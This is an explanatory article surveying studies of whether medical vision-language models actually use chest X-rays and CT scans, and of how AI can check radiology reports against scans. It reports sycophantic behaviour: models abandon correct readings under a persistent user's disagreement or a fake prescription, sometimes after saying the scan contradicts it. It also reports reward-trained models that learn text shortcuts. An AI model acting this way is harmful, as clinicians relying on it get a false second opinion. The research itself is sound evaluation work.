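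In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced images with very similar ones that had a different correct answer. This reduced the accuracy of small vision-language models by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical tests, compared with 48 to 61 points on tests with everyday images and charts. Part of the difference may be due to low initial accuracy on the medical tests, which left less room for a drop. In a related comparison, the basic 7-billion-parameter model answered only 56.5% of medical questions correctly with the real images.

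Training can make the problem worse. In the same comparison, a version trained with rewards for correct answers to medical questions with images scored 58.8% with the images and 54.8% without them. It had apparently learned more about the questions than about the scans. Zafar and colleagues then trained a version with an added reward for changing its answer when the image was swapped. Its accuracy with real images rose to 63.3%, but when the researchers scrambled the images, it kept the same answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original model. These are small models built on an older base, so the results are weak evidence about today's largest models.

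Lotfinia and colleagues carried out the most thorough audit of this kind, with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Most of the questions ask whether a particular finding is present. Suppose the question is whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, it does, and the model correctly answers yes. The researchers then make two swaps:

- In the same-label swap, they replace the X-ray with one from another patient who also has pneumonia. The answer should stay the same.
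- In the opposite-label swap, they use an X-ray from a patient without pneumonia. The answer should change to no.

The evaluation covered eight systems: five vision-language models, two text-only models and an image classifier called RAD-DINO. For each system, the table includes only the questions it had initially answered correctly. A perfect reader would score 100% in both columns.

| System | Answer stayed the same (same label) | Answer changed (opposite label) | Category |
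|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | Uses the image |
| Gemma 4 26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | Uses the image |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | Uses the image |
| Mistral Small 4 | 86.4% | 15.0% | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 100% | 0% | Ignores the image |
| MedGemma 27B and DeepSeek-R1 7B (text only) | 100% | 0% | Ignores the image |

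LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, answered yes to every question regardless of the X-ray. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same (13.6%) as when it was reversed (15.0%), so it was reacting to something in the images other than the finding. The other three vision-language models and the classifier did respond to the finding, but they left roughly half of their correct answers unchanged when a new X-ray made the opposite answer correct. All eight systems fell into the same categories on 1,380 questions from a second hospital.

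If a system keeps its answer after a swap, it may have ignored the new X-ray or misread it, and this method can't easily distinguish the two. The share of answers that changed in the opposite-label swap minus the share that changed in the same-label swap equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement X-rays. For Gemma 4 this is about 0.31, so its sensitivity and specificity average about 65%. The swaps therefore measure how well a system reads unfamiliar X-rays when guessing the more likely answer no longer helps.

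Ordinary accuracy doesn't show these differences. The text-only MedGemma, which saw no X-rays, got 55.3% of all 2,548 questions right, ahead of LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral Small 4 (46.6%). It got 91.8% right on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, mostly by answering yes. On a separate set of questions asking whether a sentence from a report correctly described the X-ray, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL were no better than the text-only model at telling right sentences from wrong ones, once the researchers adjusted for the uneven mix of answers.

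The two radiologists who read the 200 X-rays scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The systems' main weakness was false positives. Even the four that used the image reported the finding in 40 to 49% of the X-rays that did not show it. If a hospital used one of these four to check reports for a missed finding, the system would wrongly flag nearly half of the correct reports. On a separate set of 80 X-rays that all showed the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering yes, while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%.

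Lotfinia and colleagues also took 100 X-rays and covered the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. Covering it changed between 20.5% and 27.7% of the correct answers from the three vision-language models that used the image. It changed 13.3% of one radiologist's correct answers and 38.4% of the other's. By this measure, the models relied on the marked area about as much as the radiologists did. However, the marks were imprecise, and the uncovered part of the X-ray often still held clues. The models were also no more confident in the answers that depended on the marked area, so a hospital could not use a model's confidence to check whether its answer relied on the right part of the X-ray.

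The audit probably understates what the systems can do, because they received images of only 224 by 224 pixels. The radiologists saw 512 by 512, which is also far below what they use at work. The labels came from reports, so they have the problems described above. All eight systems were open-weight models, some of them small or old, so the results do not show whether the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use the image.

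Anyone with access to those models could find out, because the swaps require only the models' answers. A hospital could run the same test on any product it is considering, using a few thousand of its own X-rays and labels its radiologists have checked.

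## When the report and the scan disagree, which do AI models follow?

AI models mostly follow the report. In several tests from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave vision-language models a chest X-ray and a text that contradicted it, and most of the answers matched the text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the text at least as often as small open models did. Following the report can be sensible for a model that reads X-rays badly, but then the model cannot check the report for misses like the woman's liver lesion.

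### Swapping the text or the image

In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of X-rays and reports. Half were normal, and half showed exactly one of five conditions, such as fluid around the lung. The models received each X-ray with a text about the patient and had to say whether the X-ray was abnormal, yes or no.

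The researchers then created conflicts in two ways:

- In the text swap, they kept the X-ray and replaced the text with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. A normal X-ray might now come with a text describing fluid around the lung. The correct answer was what the X-ray showed.
- In the image swap, they kept the text and replaced the X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. They still scored the answer against the original diagnosis, which now matched only the text.

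A high score in the image swap therefore means that the model ignored the X-ray it received. The table gives the accuracy of four models. The last two rows show calculated accuracy for imaginary models that each use only one source and read it as well as GPT-5 does.

| Model | Matching pair | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
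| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Imaginary model that uses only the text | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.83 | – |
| Imaginary model that uses only the image | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | – | 0.67 |

A text-only model that gets 83% of matching pairs right will get those same 83% wrong when the text comes from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, leaving a score of 0.17. GPT-5 scores within 0.01 of the text-only model in every column, so its answers give almost no sign that it used the X-rays.

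The drop to 0.18 and the near-constant 0.82 are the same finding. Both swaps produce an X-ray and a text that disagree, and only the scoring differs, so a model's two scores should add up to about 1, as they do for all four models. GPT-5 gave the text's answer in about 82% of conflicts.

Medical training did not solve the problem. MedGemma, Google's medical model, gave the text's answer in 72% of conflicts. Adding the X-ray also made it less accurate, lowering its score from 0.81 with the text alone to 0.76 with both.

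The published flip rates are harder to interpret. Restrepo and colleagues define the flip rate as the share of a model's correct answers that became wrong, and they report 62% for GPT-5 in the text swap. But GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.18, which means at least 78% of its correct answers became wrong. The published rates are probably shares of all cases.

The same group had found the pattern a year earlier in six open models. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 chest X-rays and 2,000 eye scans from a glaucoma dataset, and also measured the models' confidence. After a text swap the models were overconfident, and LLaVA-Med and Llama 3.2 were less accurate when they were more confident. A hospital therefore could not rely on low confidence to reveal a conflict between the report and the scan.

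### Which text did the models read?

The referring doctor writes the indication, or reason for the scan, before the radiologist looks at the image, and the radiologist writes the findings and impression afterwards. A model that follows the findings or impression over the image is therefore relying on someone who has seen it, which is not true of a model that follows the indication.

The 2026 paper calls the text given to models a "report" in some places and "clinical indication/history" in others. In the 2025 study, the text was the radiology report with uncertain findings removed. The models in the 2026 study probably also read at least part of the report, because that study uses the same method and data source, and one of its prompts told models to put the image before the "textual report".

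Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, show how much the choice matters. They trained simple classifiers to predict the same five conditions in 15,000 examinations from another collection, using labels that software extracted from the reports.

| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| One X-ray | 0.643 |
| Two X-rays | 0.694 |
| Indication | 0.749 |
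| Two X-rays and indication | 0.780 |
| Findings and impression | 0.979 |

The last result is so high because the labels came from the same text. The AUC stayed above 0.973 even after Shahid and Iqbal removed the names of the conditions, their synonyms and other descriptive phrases. The indication also did better than two X-rays, but the image software in this study was trained on everyday photographs, not X-rays. Software trained on X-rays might do better than the indication.

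Restrepo and colleagues also used labels extracted from reports. If their models were given those reports, the text contained the answer, so a text-only accuracy of 0.83 is weak evidence of medical skill, and the comparison between text and image favoured the text. The result of the swaps is more robust, because the labels affect how the researchers scored an answer but not which source the model followed.

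### Irrelevant earlier reports

Hospital software may add a patient's older reports to the prompt automatically. To test the effect, Restrepo and colleagues used GPT-5 to write five reports dated three to twelve months before the current X-ray: a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a chest X-ray. If the current X-ray was abnormal, all the earlier reports were normal, and vice versa.

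Weaker models became less accurate as the researchers added reports. With all five reports, LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.66 and MedGemma 1.5's from 0.85 to 0.71. GPT-5's fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro almost completely disregarded five contradictory reports, which does not fit the researchers' conclusion that models treat all text as equally informative. That conclusion may be true of the weaker models. Disregarding the reports does not show that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro used the X-ray, because the current text was still in the prompt and a model could keep its score by following only that text.

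The earlier chest X-ray is also a questionable choice for an "irrelevant" report. Unlike a normal knee X-ray, a normal chest X-ray from six months ago is some evidence, though weak, about today's.

### False notes, false reports and false images

The MC-CXR benchmark is a finer test because it first measures how each model answers from the X-ray alone. Lee and colleagues asked ten models about 240 X-rays, with 12 possible answers, and then repeated each question with extra information. For each X-ray, a radiologist had chosen a plausible but wrong finding and rewritten the indication, an earlier report and a preliminary note to suggest it, while keeping details such as the side and severity. The researchers also used two kinds of misleading image, an earlier X-ray from a different patient who had the wrong finding and an arrow pointing to the wrong place on the current X-ray.

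Suppose a model correctly identifies fluid around the lung from an X-ray alone. The researchers then add a false note that describes pneumonia. If the model switches to any other answer, it has abandoned a correct one, and if it switches to pneumonia, its new answer also matches the note. The table gives both measures, averaged over the ten models, along with the share of correct answers that models abandoned when the extra information was accurate.

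| Extra information | Abandoned: accurate version | Abandoned: misleading version | New answer is the suggested one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the X-ray | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

When the models changed their answers, they switched to the suggested one in 74.6% of cases with misleading text (713 of 956) and 17.6% with misleading images (78 of 443). Picking at random from the other 11 options would give about 9%. Misleading images mostly confused the models, while misleading text led them to a particular wrong answer. All ten models showed this difference.

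The "accurate" column shows that, surprisingly, models abandoned an average of 28.8% of their correct answers even when the extra information was accurate. They dropped 42.4% even when an arrow pointed at the real abnormality. This is partly because many of the correct answers must have been guesses, which any change to the prompt could change. Image-only accuracy ranged from 8%, no better than guessing, to 36%. The earlier reports were also real ones from the same patients, and some probably described a different problem from the one on the current X-ray.

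Compared with an accurate version, a false preliminary note raised the share of abandoned answers by 65 percentage points, a false earlier report by 33, and a false indication by only 14. Most of the 45.6% in the table for false indications may therefore be ordinary instability rather than an effect of the false information.

The contrast between text and images is harder to interpret. A false note names the wrong finding, whereas another patient's X-ray only shows it, so the image can't mislead a model that fails to recognise the finding. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the misleading images suggested the wrong finding as clearly as the texts did. A second radiologist reviewed 51 of the cases and agreed that the false indications and earlier reports all implied the wrong finding, but confirmed the supposedly correct finding in only 43, so some of the answers treated as correct may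 have been wrong.

### Is following the text a mistake?

Both studies score the image as right and the text as wrong. In a real hospital, a model has no label showing which of the two is wrong, and reports are usually right. In the three on-call studies described earlier, a senior radiologist changed only about 6% of reports in ways that could affect treatment. With only the image, GPT-5 was right on 67% of the X-rays in the Restrepo study, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that poor at reading X-rays should usually defer to a radiologist who has seen the same image.

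The MC-CXR results support this. GPT-5.5 was right in 30.4% of cases from the image alone, 70.8% with an accurate preliminary note and 10.8% with a false one. If a share *r* of the notes is accurate, its accuracy with notes is 70.8*r* + 10.8(1 − *r*), which exceeds 30.4 once *r* is above about 0.33. The model would therefore do better with the notes than without them even if more than half were false. (The accurate notes came from the current report, so they contained the answer.)

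But one reason to think something is wrong is that adding the X-ray didn't improve the scores. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0.83 with the text alone and 0.83 with both sources, although each could get some information from the X-ray. A reader who combined the two well would at least sometimes have used the image to correct a doubtful text.

The second is that the models gave no sign of the conflict. A radiologist who saw a normal chest X-ray with a report describing a large amount of fluid would suspect that the report belonged to another patient and call a colleague. The models in these studies could not do anything similar, because Restrepo's could answer only "yes" or "no" and Lee's had to choose one of the 12 options. The results show which source the models followed, but not whether a model detected the conflict or would have reported it if asked.

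That distinction matters more for checking reports than for diagnosis. Half of Restrepo's conflicts paired an abnormal X-ray with a text from a normal patient, which resembles a case where the radiologist missed an abnormality. A model that follows the text in such cases may be accurate overall, because misses are uncommon, and still be useless for finding them. It could also do harm if a doctor mistook its agreement with the report for an independent second opinion.

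### Telling the model to prefer the image

The simplest remedy is a better instruction. Lee and colleagues tested two instructions on GPT-5.5, using the 73 X-rays it had originally read correctly. The table shows how often it changed its correct answer.

| Instruction | False earlier report | False preliminary note |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 54.8% | 76.7% |
| The current image is the primary evidence | 57.5% | 75.3% |
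| Prefer the image if the other information disagrees with it | 37.0% | 41.1% |

An instruction naming the image as the primary evidence made no clear difference, and a similar one tested by Restrepo and colleagues had no meaningful effect. But telling GPT-5.5 what to do when the text and image conflicted cut the switches caused by false notes almost by half. This suggests that the model could detect at least some of the conflicts, although it may instead have given all the text less weight.

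The trial makes the instruction look better than it would be in practice. GPT-5.5 had read all 73 X-rays correctly, so preferring the image could only help. In the other 167 cases its reading was wrong, and the same instruction could make it reject an accurate note in favour of its own mistake. The researchers did not test the instruction on those cases or rerun the accurate notes with it. They call the trial a pilot and do not claim that the instruction improves the use of evidence overall.

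Asking a model to reason first does not necessarily help. Park and Park (2026), in *When Prompts Mislead*, asked a small eye-disease model whether retinal photographs showed bleeding or drusen, which are yellow deposits. The model was right in 75% of 100 cases when the abnormality was outlined. Adding a correct sentence about the diagnosis raised accuracy to 85%, while adding a false one lowered it to 46%. When the prompt contained the false sentence and also told the model to describe the visible lesions step by step, accuracy fell to 36%, and the model recognised only 4 of the 50 cases of bleeding.

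That model has only a billion parameters and, without the outline, was barely better than guessing (58%), so the result may not apply to large models that reason at length. MC-CXR does not show whether it does, because the researchers ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with minimal reasoning.

### When the model can report a conflict

A few studies gave models the option to say that the report and the scan disagreed. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) gave four open models a chest X-ray and a report and asked whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. The researchers created 972 mismatched pairs, some with a normal X-ray and an abnormal report and others the reverse. None of the models ever answered "contradicts".

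The models failed in different ways. Qwen2-VL answered "supports" for at least 99% of the mismatched pairs, while the smaller LLaVA model gave unusable answers for most of them. Only InternVL2 chose "inconclusive" more than rarely, doing so for 14.8% of the normal X-rays paired with abnormal reports.

Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether the models detected the conflict internally without reporting it. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each model's internal activity. It distinguished matched from mismatched pairs slightly better than chance (AUC about 0.65). In InternVL2, they strengthened the activity pattern associated with a mismatch. "Inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, but "contradicts" never appeared. When they instead removed the "inconclusive" option, the model chose "contradicts" for at most 3.0% of pairs in any mismatch category, compared with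 1.3% of matched pairs.

The researchers conclude that the models were uncertain and were not hiding a conflict they had recognised. This fits the data, but the study did not test an even simpler explanation, which is that these models, all old and small by current standards, could hardly read the X-rays.

Somewhat stronger models also missed most conflicts. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), models received a clinical text with a mismatched medical image. Claude 3.5 detected 35.0% of the mismatches, GPT-4o 8.8% and Qwen2-VL 1.0%.

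Even a model that mentions the conflict may adopt the wrong answer. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), four open models answered yes-or-no questions about real scans. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user disagreed for up to ten turns and, in some conversations, attached a crude fake prescription with the opposite diagnosis. In one case, the scan showed both kidneys, but the prescription implied that it did not. One model replied that the prescription did not override the scan, which "clearly shows both kidneys", but still changed its answer to "no".

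Models often rejected the document in words but later changed their answer anyway. In 915 of 3,232 conversations with the prescription, a model rejected the document and kept the correct answer, but it switched later in 40% of those 915. The rate was 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. With one script, adding the prescription raised the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned from 45.9% to 89.6%. With another, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's share from 77.7% to 50.9%, perhaps because the suspicious document led the model to rely more on the scan.

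Pressure from a persistent user differs from the influence of a report in the patient's record, and these models have at most 8 billion parameters. Still, a hospital that tests a free-text system should check whether its final answer agrees with its explanation, even when the explanation acknowledges the conflict.

### Why models favour text

Researchers have proposed several compatible explanations for why models favor text. One is that text is easier to use, and *When Language Overrules* (2025) describes two versions of this idea from earlier work. The first is that text packs more information into fewer inputs than an image does, so it offers a shortcut to the answer. The second is that most vision-language models combine a language model trained on trillions of words with an image component trained on much less data, so the text side starts out stronger.

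Another explanation concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input contributes to a model's next word. That amount depends partly on a numerical "key" for each piece of text or image. According to *MaLoRA* (2025), the keys for images fall outside the range the language model learned from text, which can distort how much attention the image receives. Eldagla and colleagues found that InternVL2 gave slightly less attention to the X-ray when the report did not match it, but they acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

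As described earlier, training that rewards only correct answers can reinforce the habit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same pattern of higher accuracy on medical questions but weaker use of the image. Reports are an even stronger shortcut than the wording of a question. When developers take the correct answers from reports and also give the model those reports, as in the last row of Shahid and Iqbal's table, the model can score almost perfectly without learning anything about the image.

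Models may not have a fixed preference for text, though. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) compared how models resolve a conflict when the same evidence arrives as text or as an image. Their preference changed with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the mix of evidence, and no single factor reliably predicted it. The chest X-ray studies are consistent with this if the models followed the text because it was the clearer source in those tests. Models might follow the X-ray instead if they could read it as well as a classifier does, or if the report were vaguer.

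### Training remedies

So far, training has helped only partly. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, extra training on examples of conflict reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. Zafar and colleagues rewarded a small model for changing its answer when they swapped the image, which reduced the share of questions it got wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one from 14.0% to 6.0%. But some of the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training data, and the model received only a question with each image. Nobody has shown that the method helps when a full report contradicts the scan.

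Other proposals process the text before the model answers. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that filters out appeals to authority and emotion and makes the model start from the visual evidence. The prompt raised resistance to such pressure to as much as 94.7%. Filtering works here because a claim such as "a senior doctor disagrees" contains no information about the scan. A report can't be filtered out this way because it usually contains the best available reading of the image.

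Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models*, propose a system that requires different sources of clinical evidence to agree before it gives a diagnosis. This would suit reports better because a conflict would hold up the diagnosis, and neither source would automatically override the other. It would work only if the system read the scan before it saw the report, or at least independently of it. Otherwise, the system could take its reading of the scan from the report, and the two would agree whatever the scan showed.

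## Can an AI tell whether a report matches its scan?

An AI can accurately compare a report with a classifier's scores for a scan. In a test published in November 2026, a small language model judged 98.5% of such pairs correctly. But the scores can be wrong, and deciding whether the report or the classifier has misread the scan is much harder. When researchers showed vision-language models a CT scan and asked whether real corrections to the report were right, the models did worse than a program that approved every correction would have.

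### Two designs

In the first design, a vision-language model receives the scan and the report together and answers whether they agree, without being limited to a fixed list of findings. Wu, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Multimodal Large Language Models for Radiology Report Error-checking*, built an early system of this kind by training an open model on 17,000 chest X-rays and reports, with errors inserted into half of the reports. The system output only Y for a mistake or N for none, so a radiologist who receives a Y has to recheck the entire X-ray and report to find out why.

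Newer models can explain their answers, but they may still be following the text, as in the tests described earlier. A location is more useful than an explanation because a person can check that spot on the scan. In *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues (2024) trained a network to check both the finding and its position. They report that its corrections improved report quality by more than 40%, but the reports came from AI systems, whose mistakes differ from those of radiologists.

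In the second design, an image classifier scores the scan without seeing the report, and a language model then compares the scores with the text. When they conflict, the radiologist can see both the score and the sentence, such as 0.82 for fluid around the lung and "no pleural effusion". The radiologist will notice in seconds if the language model has misread the sentence, and otherwise only needs to check whether the classifier has misread the scan.

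The classifier's reading is also independent of the report, although it may miss the same things radiologists tend to miss if it was trained on their reports. The main drawback is that the system can check only the findings on the classifier's list. A single score for "effusion" also doesn't indicate side or size, so the report and the score still match if the radiologist records a right-sided effusion as left-sided.

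In a variant, one model writes its own report from the scan and another compares it with the original report. This covers more detail, but the second model has to ignore harmless differences in wording. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, tested the comparison step on 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. Half of the pairs had clinically important differences, and half had only harmless ones. GPT-5.1 correctly identified 98.5% of the important differences but only 42.5% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best balance, at 91.5% and 84%. Having the models list the differences first and then judge each one raised GPT-5.1's score on harmless differences to 69.5% but lowered Claude's to 51%.

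### How RAD-LINTER works

*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes RAD-LINTER, which follows the second design. An existing classifier gives each chest X-ray a score from 0 to 1 for each of nine findings. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for a consumer graphics card, then takes the scores and the report as input. It outputs whether they conflict and, if so, the finding and the type of conflict.

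The table shows what counts as a conflict. Scores between 0.2 and 0.6 never do.

| Wording in the report | Score of 0.6 or more | Score of 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Finding is present | Match | Conflict |
| Finding is possible | Conflict | Match |
| Finding is absent | Conflict | Match |
| Finding is not mentioned | Conflict | Match |

The second row is debatable, because a radiologist may have good reason to write "possible" when the classifier's score is high. Cheng and colleagues describe the row as a convention of the test, not a clinical rule.

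The first test used errors inserted into reports. A model that received only the reports reached an F1 score of 90.5 out of 100, so a high score did not show that a system had compared the report with the scan.

For the new test, they left the reports unchanged and varied the scores. Each group in the test crosses two real reports with two real sets of scores from other patients. Here are the four pairs for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung:

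| Report | Atelectasis score | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A: "no atelectasis" | High | Conflict |
| A: "no atelectasis" | Low | Match |
| B: "atelectasis is present" | High | Match |
| B: "atelectasis is present" | Low | Conflict |

Both sets of scores agree with both reports on the other eight findings, so only atelectasis can cause a conflict. A checker that reads only the reports receives identical input in the first two rows, so it must give the same answer for both and gets one right and one wrong. The same happens with report B. A checker that reads only the scores has the same problem with the two high scores and the two low ones. Either checker gets exactly half of the pairs right and never gets a whole group right.

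A checker can still use a shortcut when report A contains no abnormality. Any high score then signals a conflict, so the checker can detect it without matching the score to a finding. Cheng and colleagues tested this shortcut with a simple program that received only summaries, such as the number of reported findings and the highest score. It got 94% of pairs right in the groups where the shortcut was available but only 56.3% in the 64 groups where report A contained another abnormality. RAD-LINTER got 98.3% right in those 64 groups, which is good evidence that it matches individual findings to their scores.

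The main comparison was with a rule-based checker given the same reports and scores. It searches for each finding's name and for words such as "no" or "possible" within 50 characters of it.

| Measure | RAD-LINTER | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged correctly (524 pairs) | 98.5% | 80.5% |
| Groups with all four pairs correct (131 groups) | 94.4% | 56.5% |
| Conflicts flagged | 97.7% | 85.5% |
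| Matching pairs wrongly flagged | 0.6% | 24.4% |
| Pairs judged correctly in a second test (724 pairs) | 93.4% | 75.3% |

The first test included only reports that two automatic labelling programs interpreted the same way. The second test didn't have this requirement, so its reports probably contained more ambiguous wording.

Training was essential. Before it, the same language model got 52.7% of pairs right because it flagged most pairs of both kinds.

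The rule-based checker did just as well as RAD-LINTER when a finding had a high score but the report denied or did not mention it, flagging 98.2% of these conflicts compared with RAD-LINTER's 97.4%. A missed finding would produce this type of conflict, so a hospital looking only for misses may gain little sensitivity from a language model. RAD-LINTER was better at recognising when a radiologist had affirmed a finding or expressed doubt about it, so it avoided most of the false alarms.

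### Agreement with the scores is not accuracy

The 98.5% measures how often RAD-LINTER correctly judged whether a report agreed with the classifier's scores. Nobody checked the X-rays to see whether the report or the scores were right. If the classifier gives a healthy lung a high score for atelectasis and the radiologist correctly writes "no atelectasis", RAD-LINTER counts as correct only if it flags the report.

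In practice, the system would repeat every mistake the classifier makes. If the classifier had 95% specificity for each of the nine findings and its errors were independent, even a system with a perfect language model would flag 37% of the correct reports on patients with none of the findings (1 − 0.95⁹). The study does not measure the classifier's accuracy. The classifier's training data also included the X-ray collection used for the test, so the classifier's scores might be less reliable on a hospital's own images.

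The comparison with rules is also less decisive than it looks. The researchers produced the correct answers by combining score thresholds with labels from another rule-based program, which classified the wording of each report. That program would score 100% by definition. RAD-LINTER had learned from 1,816 pairs labelled in the same way, while the rival checker used different word lists, which, for example, count "opacity" as a sign of a mass when the labelling program does not. Some of the 18-point gap may therefore exist because RAD-LINTER had learned the labelling program's conventions. Cheng and colleagues accept that they have not shown an advantage over rules in general.

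The test is also narrow. Atelectasis and an enlarged heart account for 99 of the 131 groups, and none concerns a pneumothorax, which can be an emergency. The researchers also revised their training method after an early version scored only 51 to 59% on the main test. They chose the new method using separate data, but they already knew the first had failed.

No pair in the test contained a report and an X-ray from the same patient. Cheng and colleagues propose testing same-patient pairs next, with radiologists judging whether each flag identifies a real error.

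### Judging real corrections

*RADAR* (March 2026), a benchmark from the University of Washington and Microsoft, has no connection with Alibaba's CT classifier of the same name. It uses real changes that senior radiologists made to trainees' reports on abdominal CT scans at an emergency department in Seattle. If the invented woman's case were included, a model would receive her CT, the trainee's report on her appendix and a proposed edit that adds the liver lesion. It would then answer three questions:

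- Do the images support the edit? (agree, partially agree or disagree)
- How serious is the problem it addresses? (critical, moderate or negligible)
- What kind of edit is it? (correction, addition or clarification)

This is easier than finding the lesion unaided, because the edit shows the model what to look for. But it tests the decision that matters in a conflict between report and scan more closely than RAD-LINTER does, since the model has to judge whether a statement about the scan is true.

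The benchmark is small, with 255 real edits from 50 examinations. A radiologist with ten years' experience judged 220 of the edits to be right, 27 partly right and 8 wrong. With so few wrong edits, a model could do well by approving everything. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.2 write another 203 plausible but incorrect edits, which a radiologist checked. They call the combined edits the mixed set.

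Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-plus were each tested with 10, 20 or 50 slices of the CT, or a video of all of them. On the 274 edits in the mixed test set, the models matched the radiologist's first answer in 46% to about 70% of cases. The best combined score, which requires all three answers to be right, was 0.34, from Gemini 3 Pro with 50 slices.

The next table compares the models with an imaginary program that always answers "agree", "negligible" and "addition". The program's figures follow from the published counts, which give only a minimum for all three answers together.

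| Question | Models, mixed set | Fixed answer, mixed set | Models, real edits only | Fixed answer, real edits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the edit right? | 46–69% | 48% | 42–80% | 86% |
| How serious is it? | 46–56% | 51% | 41–65% | 76% |
| What kind is it? | 78–84% | 70% | 79–87% | 72% |
| All three | 17–34% | At least 19% | 22–40% | At least 35% |

On real edits, no model did as well as the fixed answers on either of the first two questions. The models clearly beat the fixed answers only at identifying the kind of edit, which they can usually do from the text.

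Accuracy on the real edits alone can also be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the video, agreed with the radiologist on the most real edits (80%), but its two published accuracies imply that it rejected only about 24 of the 121 artificial wrong edits in the test set. Gemini 3 Pro, given 20 slices, agreed on fewer real edits (66%) but rejected about 89 of the wrong ones, so it would be far more useful for stopping a bad change.

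It is unclear how much the models relied on the scan. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement on the mixed set was 69% with 10 slices and 68% with 50, even though 10 evenly spaced slices could easily miss a 9-millimetre lesion. The models may have read the additional slices badly, or judged many edits by how plausible they sounded. Rerunning the test without images would help distinguish these explanations, but the study includes no such run.

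### Why inserted errors can be easier to spot

Real errors are scarce and hard to confirm, so most other tests use errors inserted by a language model. *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to add three of 12 possible kinds of error to each chest X-ray report. A clinician considered 83 of 100 altered reports plausible. The study did not test any checkers.

Plausible reports can still contain clues that they were altered. In one of their published examples, the findings rule out fluid around the lungs, but the altered impression includes "a moderate left pleural effusion". In another, the findings place the end of a breathing tube 4.3 mm above the point where the windpipe divides, while the impression places it 4.3 cm above. A text-only model could catch both errors by comparing the findings with the impression. Wu and colleagues replaced important terms at random, which produced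 phrases such as "compressive calcinoses" that no radiologist would write.

Even well-written inserted errors can contain statistical patterns that a model learns to recognize. Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, trained small text-only models to find contradictions they had inserted into reports, some by swapping words such as "mild" and "severe". When they left particular word pairs out of the training data, the models found up to 26 percentage points fewer of the errors that used those words. The models had apparently learned some of the swaps as well as how to compare two sections of a report. Their largest model found 97% of the inserted errors. On seven real errors that doctors had later corrected in addenda, the best small model found four, all of which named the wrong side of the body. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate,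 but they suggest that the 97% may be a poor guide to performance on real mistakes.

Inserted omissions may also be easier to detect than real ones, because researchers create them by deleting findings that a radiologist saw and reported. The findings that radiologists miss are often smaller, fainter or in an unexpected place. A system could therefore detect most deleted findings and still overlook the ones that radiologists miss.

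Despite these advantages, early vision-language models did badly on inserted errors. Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CorBenchX*, created 26,326 faulty chest X-ray reports and tested nine models that received both the image and the report. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, identified 50.6% of errors, averaged over five types. About a quarter of the errors in the collection were spelling mistakes, which can be found without the image. Every report contained an error, so the test could not measure the false-alarm rate.

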